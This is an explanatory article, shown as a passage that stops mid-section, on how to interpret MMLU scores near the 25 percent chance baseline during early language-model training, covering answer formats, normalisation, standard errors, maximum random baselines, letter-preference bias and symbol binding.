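# Noise and the 25 percent baseline in MMLU scores during early language-model training

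## How MMLU is scored and what 25 percent means

Massive Multitask Language Understanding, or MMLU, is a multiple-choice test for language models. It covers 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law, and each question has four options, so a model that guesses at random should get about 25 percent right. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* to measure what models learn from their training text. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists MMLU among the tests on which frontier systems meet or exceed human performance. But small models, and large models early in training, often score within a point or two of 25 percent, and their scores fluctuate from one measurement to the next. A change from 25 to 26.5 percent may reflect learning or only noise.

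### What developers do with early scores

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given any stretch of text, it outputs a probability for every token that could come next, and training adjusts the model to give higher probabilities to the tokens that actually come next. A base model has had only this training. Instruction tuning comes later and turns a base model into an assistant that answers requests. Training runs last for billions or trillions of tokens, and developers periodically save a copy of the model, called a checkpoint. Scoring each checkpoint on MMLU and plotting the scores against training tokens gives a learning curve. Two runs of the same recipe will produce somewhat different curves, because each run starts from random parameter values and may also process its data in a random order. A number called the seed determines these random choices.

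Benchmarks such as MMLU began as a way to make claims about finished models. Developers now also use them to decide how to train models, as *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (Madaan, Singh and colleagues, 2024) points out. A full-size run costs too much to repeat for every idea, so developers test ideas on proxy models, which are small models that stand in for the large one. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers choose training data this way. They train one small model on each candidate dataset, score them all, and keep the dataset whose model scores highest. The paper's own proxies each have 2 billion parameters and are trained on 100 billion tokens. Developers can choose architectures and hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, in the same way. They can also use the early part of a large run's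 score curve to check that the run is on track.

All of these uses depend on differences between scores, often small ones, at a stage when a model may score barely above the 25 percent expected from guessing. A mistake at this stage has larger consequences later, because the winning dataset is used in the expensive training run.

### The questions

Graduate and undergraduate students collected MMLU's 15,908 questions by hand from free online sources, including practice material for the Graduate Record Examination and the United States Medical Licensing Examination. Some subjects have separate tests at different levels, such as high school psychology and professional psychology. Five questions per subject serve as worked examples, about 1,540 form a validation set, and the rest form the test set, which has at least 100 questions per subject. Hendrycks and colleagues report 14,079 test questions,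 but later studies use 14,042.

Crowd workers without special training scored 34.5 percent, less than ten points above guessing. Experts would score an estimated 89.8 percent, a figure based partly on real exam results and partly on educated guesses. The versions of OpenAI's GPT-3, the leading model of the time, with 2.7, 6.7 and 13 billion parameters scored 25.9, 24.9 and 26.0 percent, so a roughly fivefold increase in size raised the score by only a tenth of a point. Only the largest version, with 175 billion parameters, scored clearly above chance, at 43.9 percent.

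Researchers disagree about how to average MMLU scores. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), who maintain a widely used evaluation library, argue in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* that every question should count equally. They warn that averaging the 57 subject scores instead can shift the result by several percentage points. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *OLMES*, a proposed standard for evaluating base models, chose the average over subjects because it better represents the range of fields. In their figures for 15 base models, the two methods differ by less than the warning suggests, at most 1.6 points, and by no more than 0.7 for models that score 30 or below. On a curve that moves between 25 and 27, 0.7 points is about a third of the range.

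### From probabilities to an answer

A base model has not been trained to follow instructions, so when given only a question, it may well continue with another question. Evaluators therefore seldom ask it to write an answer. They give it the question as a prompt and compare the probabilities it assigns to the four possible answers. Biderman and colleagues note that this method can rank models that are too weak to produce good text.

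The prompt usually opens with solved questions so that the model can infer what should come next, a method called few-shot prompting. MMLU comes with five fixed examples per subject, and "5-shot" in a results table means that the prompt included all five.

Suppose the prompt is x and a possible answer consists of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on up to yₘ. The log-likelihood of the answer is the sum

log P(y | x) = log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

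Each term is the logarithm of the probability of one token, given everything before it. The option with the highest sum counts as the model's answer. A question scores 1 if that answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and the MMLU score is the percentage of questions that score 1.

What the four "possible answers" are depends on the format. In the lettered format, the prompt lists the options and the evaluator compares the letters. Here is an invented question laid out in that way:

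```
The following are multiple choice questions (with answers)
about high school biology.

[five solved questions]

Which gas do plants take from the air for photosynthesis?
A. oxygen
B. nitrogen
C. carbon dioxide
D. hydrogen
Answer:
```

The cloze format leaves out the four option lines, so "Answer:" comes directly after the question. The solved examples show only the text of the right answer, and the evaluator compares the probabilities of the full answer texts. Papers also call the lettered format "standard MMLU" or the "multiple-choice formulation" (MCF), and the cloze format the "completion formulation" (CF) or "MMLU-Cloze".

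A small base model might produce these numbers, with natural logarithms:

| Option | Probability of the letter | Log | Probability of the text | Log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. oxygen | 0.31 | −1.17 | 0.12 | −2.12 |
| B. nitrogen | 0.27 | −1.31 | 0.03 | −3.51 |
| C. carbon dioxide | 0.22 | −1.51 | 0.18 | −1.71 |
| D. hydrogen | 0.12 | −2.12 | 0.02 | −3.91 |

In the lettered format the model answers A, which is wrong. In the cloze format it answers "carbon dioxide", which is right. The 0.18 is the product of two token probabilities, 0.20 for "carbon" and 0.90 for "dioxide" after "carbon". The same model therefore scores 0 or 1 on the same question depending on the format.

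The example also shows that the score depends only on which option the model ranks highest. The probability of C could climb from 0.22 to 0.30 over weeks of training without changing the lettered score, because A would still be ahead. Qian and colleagues make the same point about accuracy in general, noting that a steady rise in the correct option's probability does not improve accuracy until that option overtakes the others.

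In the lettered format, each letter is a single token, so one pass through the model gives all four probabilities, while the cloze format may need four passes. The lettered prompt also includes all the options. A cloze prompt leaves out the alternatives, so it cannot properly handle an option such as "none of the above". But the lettered layout is unusual for a model trained only to continue text, and small typographical details cause problems. Most tokenisers treat a letter at the start of a line and the same letter after a space as different tokens, so Gu and colleagues put a space before each label in the list to match the letter after "Answer:".

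In a hybrid format, the prompt lists the options and the evaluator compares their full texts. Its scores usually fall between those of the other two formats, and few evaluators use it during development.

### Length and wording in cloze scores

Comparing letters is simple because every letter is one token long. Answer texts differ in length, and each extra token adds a negative number to the sum. Suppose option C were worded "carbon dioxide from the air", and the model gave the extra three words a probability of 0.04. The log-likelihood of the correct option would drop from −1.71 to −4.93, so "oxygen" would score higher even though the model's grasp of photosynthesis had not changed.

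Evaluators have three common ways to turn log-likelihoods into a ranking. One is to leave them alone (no normalisation), which corrects for nothing and tends to favour short answers. Another divides each log-likelihood by the number of characters in the answer, to remove the penalty on length. The third is pointwise mutual information, or PMI, which subtracts the log-likelihood that the same answer has without the question:

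PMI = log P(answer | question) − log P(answer | "Answer:")

This removes the advantage of phrases that are likely whatever the question. For the example, suppose that after the bare word "Answer:" the model gives "oxygen" a probability of 0.0002, "nitrogen" and "hydrogen" 0.0001 each, and the long phrase one in a million. Counting the leading space as a character, the scores are:

| Option | None | Per character | PMI |
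|---|---|---|---|
| oxygen | −2.12 | −0.303 | 6.40 |
| nitrogen | −3.51 | −0.390 | 5.70 |
| carbon dioxide from the air | −4.93 | −0.176 | 8.88 |
| hydrogen | −3.91 | −0.435 | 5.30 |

Both corrections restore the right answer here, but neither is safe in general. Adding the same three words to "hydrogen", again at a probability of 0.04, improves its per-character score from −0.435 to −0.324, although the longer phrase is 25 times less likely and no more correct. Easily predicted words at the end of an answer raise the average. Oostermeijer (2026) found in *Accuracy and Normalized Accuracy under Length Bias* that dividing by length often over-corrects in practice and produces a bias towards long answers. Oostermeijer's proposed replacement computes each option's probability under an explicit assumption about answer lengths, and it showed less length bias than either raw or length-normalised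 scores.

Researchers disagree somewhat about which unit of length to use. EleutherAI, the research group behind the evaluation library, divides by bytes because the number of tokens depends on how a particular model splits text. Gu and colleagues answer that the division is only used to rank options within one model, where the tokeniser is fixed. That seems right, though the choice hardly matters when answers are long or similar in length.

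Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) make the case for PMI in *Surface Form Competition*. A language model spreads its probability over every possible string, including many that mean the same thing. In one of their examples, the question is what a person should use to submerge himself in water, and the only sensible option is "Whirlpool bath". A model may put most of its probability on "Bathtub", which is a good answer but not one of the options, and leave little for "Whirlpool bath". In the photosynthesis question, the four options together receive only 0.35, and some of the rest presumably goes to "CO2". PMI measures how much the question raises the probability of each phrase, so rare phrases are not at a disadvantage. With the largest GPT-3, a version of PMI raised accuracy on the science test OpenBookQA from 33.2 to 58.0 percent. On HellaSwag, a test of plausible continuations, it lowered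 accuracy from 57.6 to 53.5 percent, while dividing by length gave 77.2 percent.

The choice of normalisation matters less for MMLU, but it still changes the scores. Across the 15 base models Gu and colleagues tested, cloze scores averaged 39.5 with no normalisation and 42.2 with either PMI or division by characters. PMI was best for eight models and division by characters for seven. Their standard uses division by characters because PMI needs an extra calculation for every answer. For Pythia-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, the three methods gave 29.5, 31.1 and 32.3. If the caption doesn't state the normalisation, a cloze curve is therefore uncertain by almost three points, even before accounting for noise.

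### What a score near 25 can mean

The random baseline is the expected score from uniform guessing, which is one divided by the number of answer options. MMLU questions have four options, so the baseline is 25 percent, or 3,510.5 correct answers out of 14,042. This is an average over many guessers, and any single one will score somewhat above or below it.

A model can also score about 25 percent without guessing at random, for example by answering B to every question. Its score is then the share of questions whose correct answer is B, which is close to a quarter because the answer key is roughly balanced. This behaviour is common enough in weak models that Gu and colleagues discuss it as a known problem with the lettered format.

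A model that scores near 25 percent might have learned a fair amount of biology and law but still be unable to connect an answer with its letter, a skill that researchers call symbol binding. This seems to be true of Pythia-6.7B, which scored 25.4 in the lettered format and 37.7 in the cloze format. If a model knows a fraction k of the answers and guesses uniformly on the rest, its expected score is k + (1 − k)/4, so k is the score's distance above 25 divided by 75. By this conversion, the lettered score corresponds to knowing about half a percent of the answers and the cloze score to about 17 percent. These fractions are rough, because real models do not divide questions neatly into known and unknown, and some wrong options may be implausible enough to rule out without knowing the subject. But the gap between the fractions is far too wide for the conversion to explain.

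The lettered score alone does not distinguish these models. Counting how often each model picks each letter identifies the one that always answers B, and a cloze run identifies the one with knowledge it cannot express as a letter. A more thorough check is to repeat every question with the options rotated through all four positions. Gu and colleagues considered this for their standard but decided the gain did not justify the extra computing. Instead, they run both the lettered and cloze formats and report the higher score. For a weak model, this is usually the cloze score, which the order of the options does not affect.

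## How much a guessing model's score varies

The spread of guessers' scores around 25 percent depends only on the number of questions and the number of options per question, so anyone can calculate it without running a model. A change in score during training is weak evidence that the model has learned anything if guessing could easily produce the same change.

### The margin around one score

Let p be the probability of guessing a question correctly, here 0.25, and let n be the number of questions. One guess adds 1 to the number of correct answers with probability p and 0 otherwise, which gives it a variance of p(1 − p). The variances of independent guesses add up, so the total has variance np(1 − p). Dividing the total by n turns it into a score and divides the variance by n². The square root of the result is the standard error, the typical distance between a guesser's score and 25 percent:

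SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

For 14,042 questions, the standard error of a guesser's score is 0.37 percentage points, or about 51 questions. With this many questions, guessers' scores closely follow a bell curve, so 95 percent of them fall within 1.96 standard errors (0.72 points) of the average, between 24.3 and 25.7 percent. Madaan and colleagues applied the same formula to 210 checkpoints that scored near chance and also got an average margin of 0.72 points.

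The margin shrinks with the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many questions. Scores on small subsets of the test are therefore very noisy. MMLU's smallest subjects have 100 questions each, which gives a margin of 8.5 points, so scores from 17 to 33 percent are not unusual for a guesser. Averaging the 57 subject scores, instead of counting every question equally, gives these small subjects more weight and widens the margin for the whole test. That margin is still at most 8.5/√57, or 1.1 points, because every subject has at least 100 questions.

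Two of the three smaller GPT-3 models scored 25.9 and 26.0 percent. If these scores are averages over questions, they are just above the range for a guessing model on the full test.

A checkpoint scored by its log-likelihoods gets the same result every time on the same questions. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) instead treats the choice of questions as random, with the test as one sample from a very large imaginary pool of similar questions. The standard error describes how much the score would change with a fresh sample. The standard error does not include variation from training the model again with another seed. Madaan and colleagues measured that separately and found a standard deviation of 0.57 points between runs on lettered MMLU.

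### The margin around a difference

A comparison of two models includes the noise in both scores. When the scores are independent, the variance of their difference is the sum of their variances. For two guessers on full MMLU, the standard error of the difference is √(0.37² + 0.37²), or 0.52 points, and the 95 percent margin is about 1 point. Chance alone could therefore produce a gap of 0.8 points between two models near the baseline.

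Staying inside the margin does not prove that two models are equal, because a test can also miss a real difference. Its power is the probability of detecting a difference of a given size. Suppose that one recipe truly gives 25.5 percent and another 25.0. The gap is about as large as its own standard error, and a comparison on full MMLU would find it statistically significant only about one time in six. Miller gives a formula for the number of questions needed. For likelihood scoring, where a model's answer to a given question never varies, it reduces to

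n = (z₁ + z₂)² × V / δ²

Here δ is the true gap and V is the variance of the difference between the two models' scores on a single question. The constant z₁ is 1.96 for a 5 percent false-alarm rate, and z₂ is 0.84 for 80 percent power. For two independent models near chance, V = 2 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.375, so detecting a gap of 0.5 points takes roughly 118,000 questions per model, more than eight times the length of MMLU. MMLU is long enough to detect a gap of about 1.4 points with 80 percent power.

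Miller's own example arrives at 969 questions and leads to the advice that new tests should have at least 1,000. That example concerns a gap of 3 points. A gap of 0.5 points is six times smaller and needs 36 times as many questions. (The example also contains a slip. It sets V at 1/9, but its stated assumptions, uniformly distributed scores with a correlation of 0.5, give 1/12 and hence 727 questions.)

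The figure of 118,000 assumes an unpaired comparison, which treats the models as if each had answered its own set of questions. In practice both answer the same set, and a paired comparison makes use of this by subtracting the scores question by question. The difference is 0 wherever both models are right or both are wrong, so only the questions that exactly one of them gets right contribute noise. If these make up a share d of the test, then

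SE of the difference = √( (d − δ²) / n )

and for small gaps δ² hardly matters. How much pairing helps depends entirely on d. Two independent guessers split on 37.5 percent of questions, which gives the same 1-point margin as before, so for them pairing gains nothing. Suppose instead that two checkpoints of one run split on 10 percent of questions. Their margin is 0.52 points, and a gap of 0.5 points now takes about 31,000 questions. MMLU's 14,042 would be enough if they split on no more than about 4.5 percent.

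Miller recommends pairing wherever possible because it only requires keeping the results for each question. Pairing reduces noise when the same questions are easy or hard for both models, but near chance there may be little such agreement. A developer who compares two proxy models trained on different datasets should check how often only one of them answers a question correctly before relying on pairing to reduce the noise.

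### The best of many scores

The margins so far apply to one score or one comparison chosen in advance, but developers usually look at many. A guessing model's score falls outside its 95 percent interval 5 percent of the time, so across MMLU's 57 subjects this will happen by luck in about three, and the chance that it happens in at least one is about 95 percent. Anyone who searches a subject breakdown for the first signs of learning will therefore almost always find apparent signs. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 percent by the number of subjects, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5 percent or less. It widens the margin for a 100-question subject from 8.5 to about 14 points.

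Picking the best checkpoint from a learning curve also inflates a guessing model's score. Madaan and colleagues saved 21 checkpoints from each of their runs. If 21 independent guessers took the full test, the highest score would average 25.7 percent and the lowest 24.3 percent, and at least one score would fall outside the 95 percent range two times in three. On a 100-question subject, the highest score would average about 33 percent. Choosing the highest checkpoint therefore adds an apparent gain of 0.7 points on the full test, or 8 points on a subject that small, without any learning.

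These figures are too high for real checkpoints. Neighbouring checkpoints have similar parameters and usually give many of the same answers, so 21 of them offer fewer than 21 separate chances of a lucky score. For example, if the scores of any two checkpoints had a correlation of 0.75, the spread between checkpoints would be half as large, and the best of 21 would average about 25.3 percent instead of 25.7. But correlation also makes lucky scores last longer. If a checkpoint happens to answer 40 extra questions correctly, the next may also get most of them right, so the curve can stay above 25 percent for a while or drift slowly upwards, which is harder to recognise as noise than the zigzag of independent scores.

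Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, propose comparing the best of several results with the best of equally many guessers. They call the expected score of that best guesser the maximum random baseline. Let F(k) be the probability that one guesser gets at most k of the n questions right. The probability that t independent guessers all get at most k right is F(k) multiplied by itself t times, or F(k)ᵗ. Subtracting the probability that they all get at most k − 1 right leaves the probability that the best gets exactly k. The baseline is the average of k/n over these probabilities:

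maximum random baseline = (1/n) × Σ k × [ F(k)ᵗ − F(k − 1)ᵗ ], summed over k from 0 to n

When t is 1, this is the ordinary random baseline. It rises with the number of tries and falls towards 25 percent as the test gets longer. For four options, the formula gives these values in percent:

| Questions | 95% range for one guesser | Best of 10 | Best of 21 | Best of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14,042 (full test set) | 24.3–25.7 | 25.6 | 25.7 | 26.0 |
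| 1,540 (validation set) | 22.8–27.2 | 26.7 | 27.1 | 28.1 |
| 100 (smallest subjects) | 16.5–33.5 | 32 | 33 | 37 |

The column for ten guessers applies to choosing training data. If a developer trains one proxy model on each of ten candidate datasets and all ten models are guessing, the highest score will still average 25.6 percent on the full test.

Yauney and Mimno also give the probability that the best of t guessers matches or beats an observed result of c correct answers, which is 1 − F(c − 1)ᵗ. A single guesser has about a 0.7 percent chance of scoring at least 25.9 percent on full MMLU, but the best of 21 guessers has a 14 percent chance. That score is therefore much weaker evidence of above-chance performance when it is the highest point on a training curve.

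Their experiment used six language models with about 7 billion parameters, compressed to 4-bit precision, and 16 multiple-choice tasks from a collection called BIG-bench Lite, none with more than 200 questions. For each model and task, they tried up to 200 sets of solved examples in the prompt and kept the highest accuracy. They did this with one, two and four examples per prompt, which gave 288 results. Of these, 255 beat the ordinary baseline, but 56 of those, or 22 percent, failed to beat the maximum random baseline. The failures were concentrated in a few hard tasks, such as identifying languages and spotting formal fallacies. On eight of the 16 tasks, the choice of baseline never changed the result.

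They then tested whether the stricter maximum baseline could predict performance on held-out data. They chose the best prompt on three quarters of each task and scored it on the remaining quarter. The ordinary baseline correctly predicted whether the held-out score would beat chance 82 percent of the time, against 79 percent for the maximum baseline, but it mostly predicted success, and success was common. The maximum baseline produced far fewer false positives, which should probably matter more than overall accuracy to a developer deciding whether to spend a large training budget on a result.

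Published results with larger tests or fewer prompts held up better in Yauney and Mimno's reanalysis. In one set of experiments with 320 prompt templates and 1,000 questions per task, five of the 51 results that beat the ordinary baseline did not beat the stricter one. The method requires knowing t, the number of times the validation set was used, but authors seldom report it. Yauney and Mimno sampled 20 conference papers on few-shot prompting, and only one reported both a maximum over prompts and the value of t.

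The formula assumes that the guessers are independent, so it sets the threshold too high for correlated checkpoints. Yauney and Mimno describe this dependence as an unsolved difficulty for formal tests. For lettered MMLU, a bigger problem with the formula is that weak models often do not guess uniformly.

### Models that always give the same letter

Uniform guessing scores 25 percent on average for any answer key, but a model that always picks the same letter gets a score equal to that letter's share of the key. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) reports these shares for MMLU, in percent. The last column adds the 95 percent margin for a uniform guesser.

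| Field | Questions | A | B | C | D | Guesser's margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEM | 3,018 | 21.4 | 23.8 | 25.9 | 28.9 | ±1.5 |
| Social science | 3,077 | 21.7 | 23.4 | 23.8 | 31.1 | ±1.5 |
| Humanities | 4,705 | 24.2 | 24.5 | 27.1 | 24.2 | ±1.2 |
| Other | 3,242 | 23.8 | 26.8 | 24.4 | 25.0 | ±1.5 |
| All | 14,042 | 22.9 | 24.7 | 25.5 | 26.9 | ±0.7 |

Always answering A scores 22.9 percent and always answering D scores 26.9. A model that switches from A to D during training therefore gains 4 points, more than five times the margin for a guesser, without learning any answers. Moving only 18 percent of the answers from A to D, regardless of the questions, raises the expected score by 0.72 points. Both GPT-3 scores that lay just outside the guessing range are lower than the 26.9 percent from always answering D.

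The table also shows how a preference for one letter could be mistaken for differences in ability. A model that always answers D would appear to have some ability in social science, where it scores 31.1 percent, but none in the humanities, where it scores 24.2 percent. The variation is larger still between individual subjects. Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2024) found in *The Base-Rate Effect on LLM Benchmark Performance* that the share of questions whose correct answer is D has a standard deviation of 7.8 points across subjects, compared with at most 4.3 points for a uniform guesser's subject scores. The estimate of three lucky or unlucky subjects out of 57 is therefore too low for a model that strongly prefers D.

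Some models do choose the same letter for almost every question. Moore and colleagues tested GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, which answered A almost every time and scored 23.1 percent. In *Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models*, Malik, Devan and Mehra (2026) compressed a model with 752 million parameters by restricting most of its weights to three values. The compressed model scored 22.97 percent on MMLU, which is more than five standard errors below 25 and therefore significantly worse than guessing by the binomial test. It scored this low because it answered A on 13,852 of the 14,042 questions.

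These counts allow a better baseline than 25 percent. If a model picks letters without regard to the question, its expected score is the sum, over the four letters, of each letter's share of the model's answers times its share of the answer key. For the compressed model, this gives 22.9 percent, almost exactly what it scored. After some fine-tuning, the model spread its answers more evenly, with 6,801 As, 2,505 Bs, 1,248 Cs and 3,488 Ds, and its score rose to 24.31 percent. The same calculation predicts 24.4. The change in letters therefore accounts for all of the 1.3-point rise, even though the rise exceeds the margin for two guessing models. For the original uncompressed model, which answered D on 59 percent of questions, the calculation gives 26.1 percent. It scored 44.7, so it could clearly answer many of the questions despite its strong preference for D.

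Paired comparisons don't solve this problem. A model that always answers A and one that always answers D are never right on the same question, so exactly one of them is right on about half the questions. The paired margin is 1.2 points, wider than for two independent guessers, but the 4-point gap is still well above it. The test correctly detects a difference in scores that would persist on new questions from the same source, but that difference doesn't reflect knowledge.

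Malik and colleagues adopted two rules to screen out such results. A score must exceed both chance and the share of the most common correct answer by at least two standard errors, which for lettered MMLU means about 27.6 percent. The balanced accuracy must also exceed chance by two standard errors. Balanced accuracy is the average of the model's accuracies on four groups of questions, grouped by correct letter. A model that always answers D gets 100 percent on one group and 0 on the other three, so its balanced accuracy is exactly 25 percent. Moore and colleagues instead make four versions of MMLU, each with a different letter that is never correct, and report the lowest of the four scores. GPT-2 scored 0.7 percent on the version in which A is never correct. This method makes it more obvious when a model always picks the same letter, but it takes four runs, while balanced accuracy needs only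 the results that the evaluator already has.

### Small tests and related questions

The standard error formula also assumes that the questions are independent and that the test is long enough for the bell curve to be a good approximation. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies that approximation for large samples. Miller recommends the ordinary interval, the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, and considers more elaborate methods unnecessary for most tests with many questions. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) accept this interval for tests with thousands of questions but argue against it below a few hundred. In their simulations with 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true accuracy 95 percent of the time did so only 92.5 percent of the time.

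They recommend two replacements, each of which takes a few lines of code. The Wilson interval contains the true accuracies that are compatible with the observed score, with the standard error calculated from each candidate accuracy instead of from the score. A Bayesian interval starts from the assumption that all accuracies are equally likely and updates it with the results.

The choice between the ordinary interval and the Wilson interval matters little for MMLU scores near chance. Bowyer and colleagues drew the true accuracies in their simulations evenly from 0 to 100 percent, which includes the extremes, where the ordinary interval is worst and can shrink to zero width. At a true accuracy of 25 percent with 100 questions, an exact calculation shows that the ordinary interval contains the true accuracy 94.6 percent of the time and the Wilson interval 95.1 percent. The Wilson interval is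 the better default because it takes no more work to compute and also handles the very high and very low accuracies that can occur when an evaluator splits the results by correct letter.

Ordinary standard errors can be too small when questions are related. Many tests ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which add a term for the correlation within each group. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. Bowyer and colleagues found in simulations that this correction also fails when the test is small, and that only a Bayesian model that accounted for the groups gave intervals with the right coverage.

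Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, supports the warning with real results from GSM-Symbolic, a test that generates many variants of each school maths problem from a template. With 100 problems from 100 different templates, the score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points from one draw of problems to the next. With ten variants from each of ten templates, it was 9.2 points. The classical correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of questions per source and ρ is the correlation between questions from the same source. For these templates ρ was 0.74, so the 100 problems from ten templates carried about as much information as 13 unrelated ones. Ordinary 95 percent intervals contained the true score only 51 percent of the time. Resampling whole templates, a method similar to clustered standard errors, raised this to 85 percent. Qiu instead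 estimates ρ from earlier results on other questions and widens the interval accordingly, which brought coverage to between 93 and 98 percent.

Few MMLU questions are exact repeats. Stanford AIMS Lab's *MMLU* data page counts 13,937 distinct question texts among the 14,042, and even if the repeats carried no information, the margin would still round to 0.72 percentage points. The questions also come from 57 subjects, and Bowyer and colleagues argue that questions from different subtasks cannot count as one uniform sample, so evaluators should analyse each subtask separately. That is sound advice for claims about a single subject, but it seems too strict for the overall score, because every checkpoint answers the same subjects in the same proportions. Differences in difficulty between fixed subjects make the pooled interval slightly too wide, which is safer than too narrow. Qiu found the same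 on a maths test. When every draw kept the same mix of subjects and difficulty levels, ordinary 95 percent intervals contained the true score 99 percent of the time, compared with only 58 percent when the mix varied from draw to draw. A developer who saves computing by testing checkpoints on a few MMLU subjects should therefore use the same subjects every time or, better, draw the same number of questions from all 57.

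## Experiments on why models fail at lettered questions

Pythia-6.7B's much higher cloze score suggests that it fails lettered questions more because of the letters than because it lacks knowledge. But the cloze format both changes how the model answers and hides the wrong options. Several research groups have designed experiments that separate difficulty with letters from lack of knowledge more cleanly.

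### Reordering the options

*Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (Robinson, Rytting and Wingate, 2022) introduced the term symbol binding for a model's ability to connect each answer letter with its content, and proposed a test for it. A model with this ability should choose the same content wherever it appears in the list. GPT-3 failed the test on a question with the options pizza, lollipop and French beans. It answered A when pizza was listed first, and again when French beans were listed first.

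To compute their measure, the proportion of plurality agreement, they present a question with its answer options in every possible order, which gives 24 orders for four options. The score is the share of orders in which the model chooses its most frequent answer, identified by content rather than letter. A model that always picks the same content scores 100 percent even if that content is wrong, so the measure does not depend on knowing the correct answer. A model that always picks the same letter chooses each content in exactly six of the 24 orders and scores 25 percent, the lowest possible value. Random choices would score roughly 35 percent because one content comes out ahead by chance.

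Robinson and colleagues applied the test to 100 science questions from OpenBookQA. Three models scored close to 25 percent: GPT-2, a version of GPT-2 trained further on code, and Curie, a smaller version of OpenAI's InstructGPT. With scores that low, the letter or its position must have decided most of their answers. The largest InstructGPT model and Codex, OpenAI's model for writing code, were far more consistent, and GPT-3 did about half as well. Solved examples in the prompt made models more consistent.

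InstructGPT and Codex both started from GPT-3's parameters, which makes their accuracy on OpenBookQA informative (in percent, with five solved examples):

| Model | Best cloze score | Lettered score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 57.4 | 41.4 |
| InstructGPT | 58.4 | 77.4 |
| Codex | 65.6 | 83.0 |

The extra training that produced InstructGPT raised the cloze score by one point and the lettered score by 36. If the cloze score is even a rough measure of knowledge, GPT-3 already had most of the knowledge it needed but could not express its answers as letters. Part of the gain in the lettered score may also come from comparing the options, which only the lettered format allows.

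In *Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy*, Gupta, Pantoja and colleagues (2024) tested ten models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on the original MMLU and on two versions with the answer options shuffled. They gave credit only for questions that a model answered correctly both before and after a shuffle. Under this stricter count, Llama-3-70B-Instruct's score fell from 80.3 to 75.3 percent, and Gemma-7B-Instruct's from 51.7 to 38.0 percent.

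Most of this drop probably has little to do with order, because a model that guesses correctly on one version will usually miss on the other. If a model knows a fraction k of the answers and guesses the rest, its expected score falls from k + (1 − k)/4 to k + (1 − k)/16 when it must be right on both versions. This predicts a fall to 75.4 percent for Llama-3-70B-Instruct, almost exactly what happened, and to 39.6 percent for Gemma-7B-Instruct. Falcon-40B-Instruct fell furthest below its prediction, scoring 39.8 percent instead of 43.4. Part of that gap may come from the questions rather than the letters, since over 95 percent of MMLU's questions list their options in a logical order, such as rising numbers, which shuffling destroys.

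The stricter count also has a lower random baseline, because a uniform guesser gets only about 6 percent of questions right twice. A fall from 25 to 6 percent therefore shows only that the checkpoint was guessing.

### Letter preference with partial knowledge

A bias toward one letter still affects the score after a model begins to learn. If a model has learned the answers to a fraction k of the questions and gives the same letter for the rest, its expected score is k + (1 − k)s, where s is the fraction of the remaining questions for which that letter is correct. When k is 27 percent, switching the letter from A to D adds about 3 points on MMLU, compared with 4 points when k is zero.

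Moore and colleagues measured letter preference separately from knowledge by leaving out the question. Their prompt asked for the best of four options that all read "choice", with the letters in each of the 24 possible orders. Every model tested favoured A wherever it stood in the list. On real MMLU questions without solved examples, GPT-2, Mistral and Solar were more accurate when the correct answer was a letter they favoured, and the correlation between preference and accuracy was nearly perfect. The correlation was insignificant in two Llama models, so a preference measured without a question does not always carry over to real questions.

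Mistral's scores reflect both knowledge and a preference for the letter A. It scored 27.3 percent on the version of MMLU in which A is never correct, and 44.5, 46.8 and 51.2 percent on the versions that exclude B, C and D. A model that could answer 27.3 percent of the questions and chose A for the rest would score 27.3 percent on the first version and 51.5 percent on each of the other three. Mistral came fairly close to that pattern. Its ordinary MMLU score of 39.3 percent would have been hard to interpret without the other four.

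Rewording the prompt did not solve the problem. Moore and colleagues named each letter in the prompt in turn and compared the probability of the same next word, "best", so that no letter would benefit from being a more common token. This weakened the link between preference and accuracy in most of the models, but Llama 3's accuracy fell from 57.4 to 34.1 percent.

### Questions with the answer in the prompt

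The most direct way to test symbol binding is to remove the need for knowledge. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) does this with 105 questions about colours. A typical prompt states that corn is yellow, asks what colour corn is, and lists yellow and three other colours under the letters A to D. Every model tested answered all the questions correctly when they were asked without options, so any failure on the lettered version must come from the format. Each question appears four times, with the correct colour under each letter once, so a model that always gives the same letter scores exactly 25 percent.

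The colour test was run on checkpoints of Olmo 7B, a base model whose developers released its intermediate checkpoints. The score was near chance at 80,000 training steps and near 100 percent at 100,000. The full run lasted about 652,000 steps, so the model acquired the skill over a period of about 3 percent of its training. Some checkpoints that passed the colour test still did poorly on harder tests.

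Until about 80,000 steps, Olmo's trouble with letters was enough to keep its lettered MMLU score near 25 percent, whatever it had learned about the subjects. After 100,000 steps, missing knowledge is a more plausible explanation for its wrong answers. When a lettered score starts to rise at such a point, the model may have learned to match answers to their letters (symbol binding) without learning facts any faster.

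The evidence comes from a single training run, and other models may acquire the skill more gradually. Colours are also an easy case. A model that can match a single repeated word to its letter may still fail when the correct option is a long legal argument that appears nowhere else in the prompt.

### How the letter forms inside the network

Wiegreffe and colleagues also traced how successful models produce the letter. A language model passes its prompt through a stack of layers, and in each layer components called attention heads move information from one position in the prompt to another. A method called activation patching shows which layers matter:

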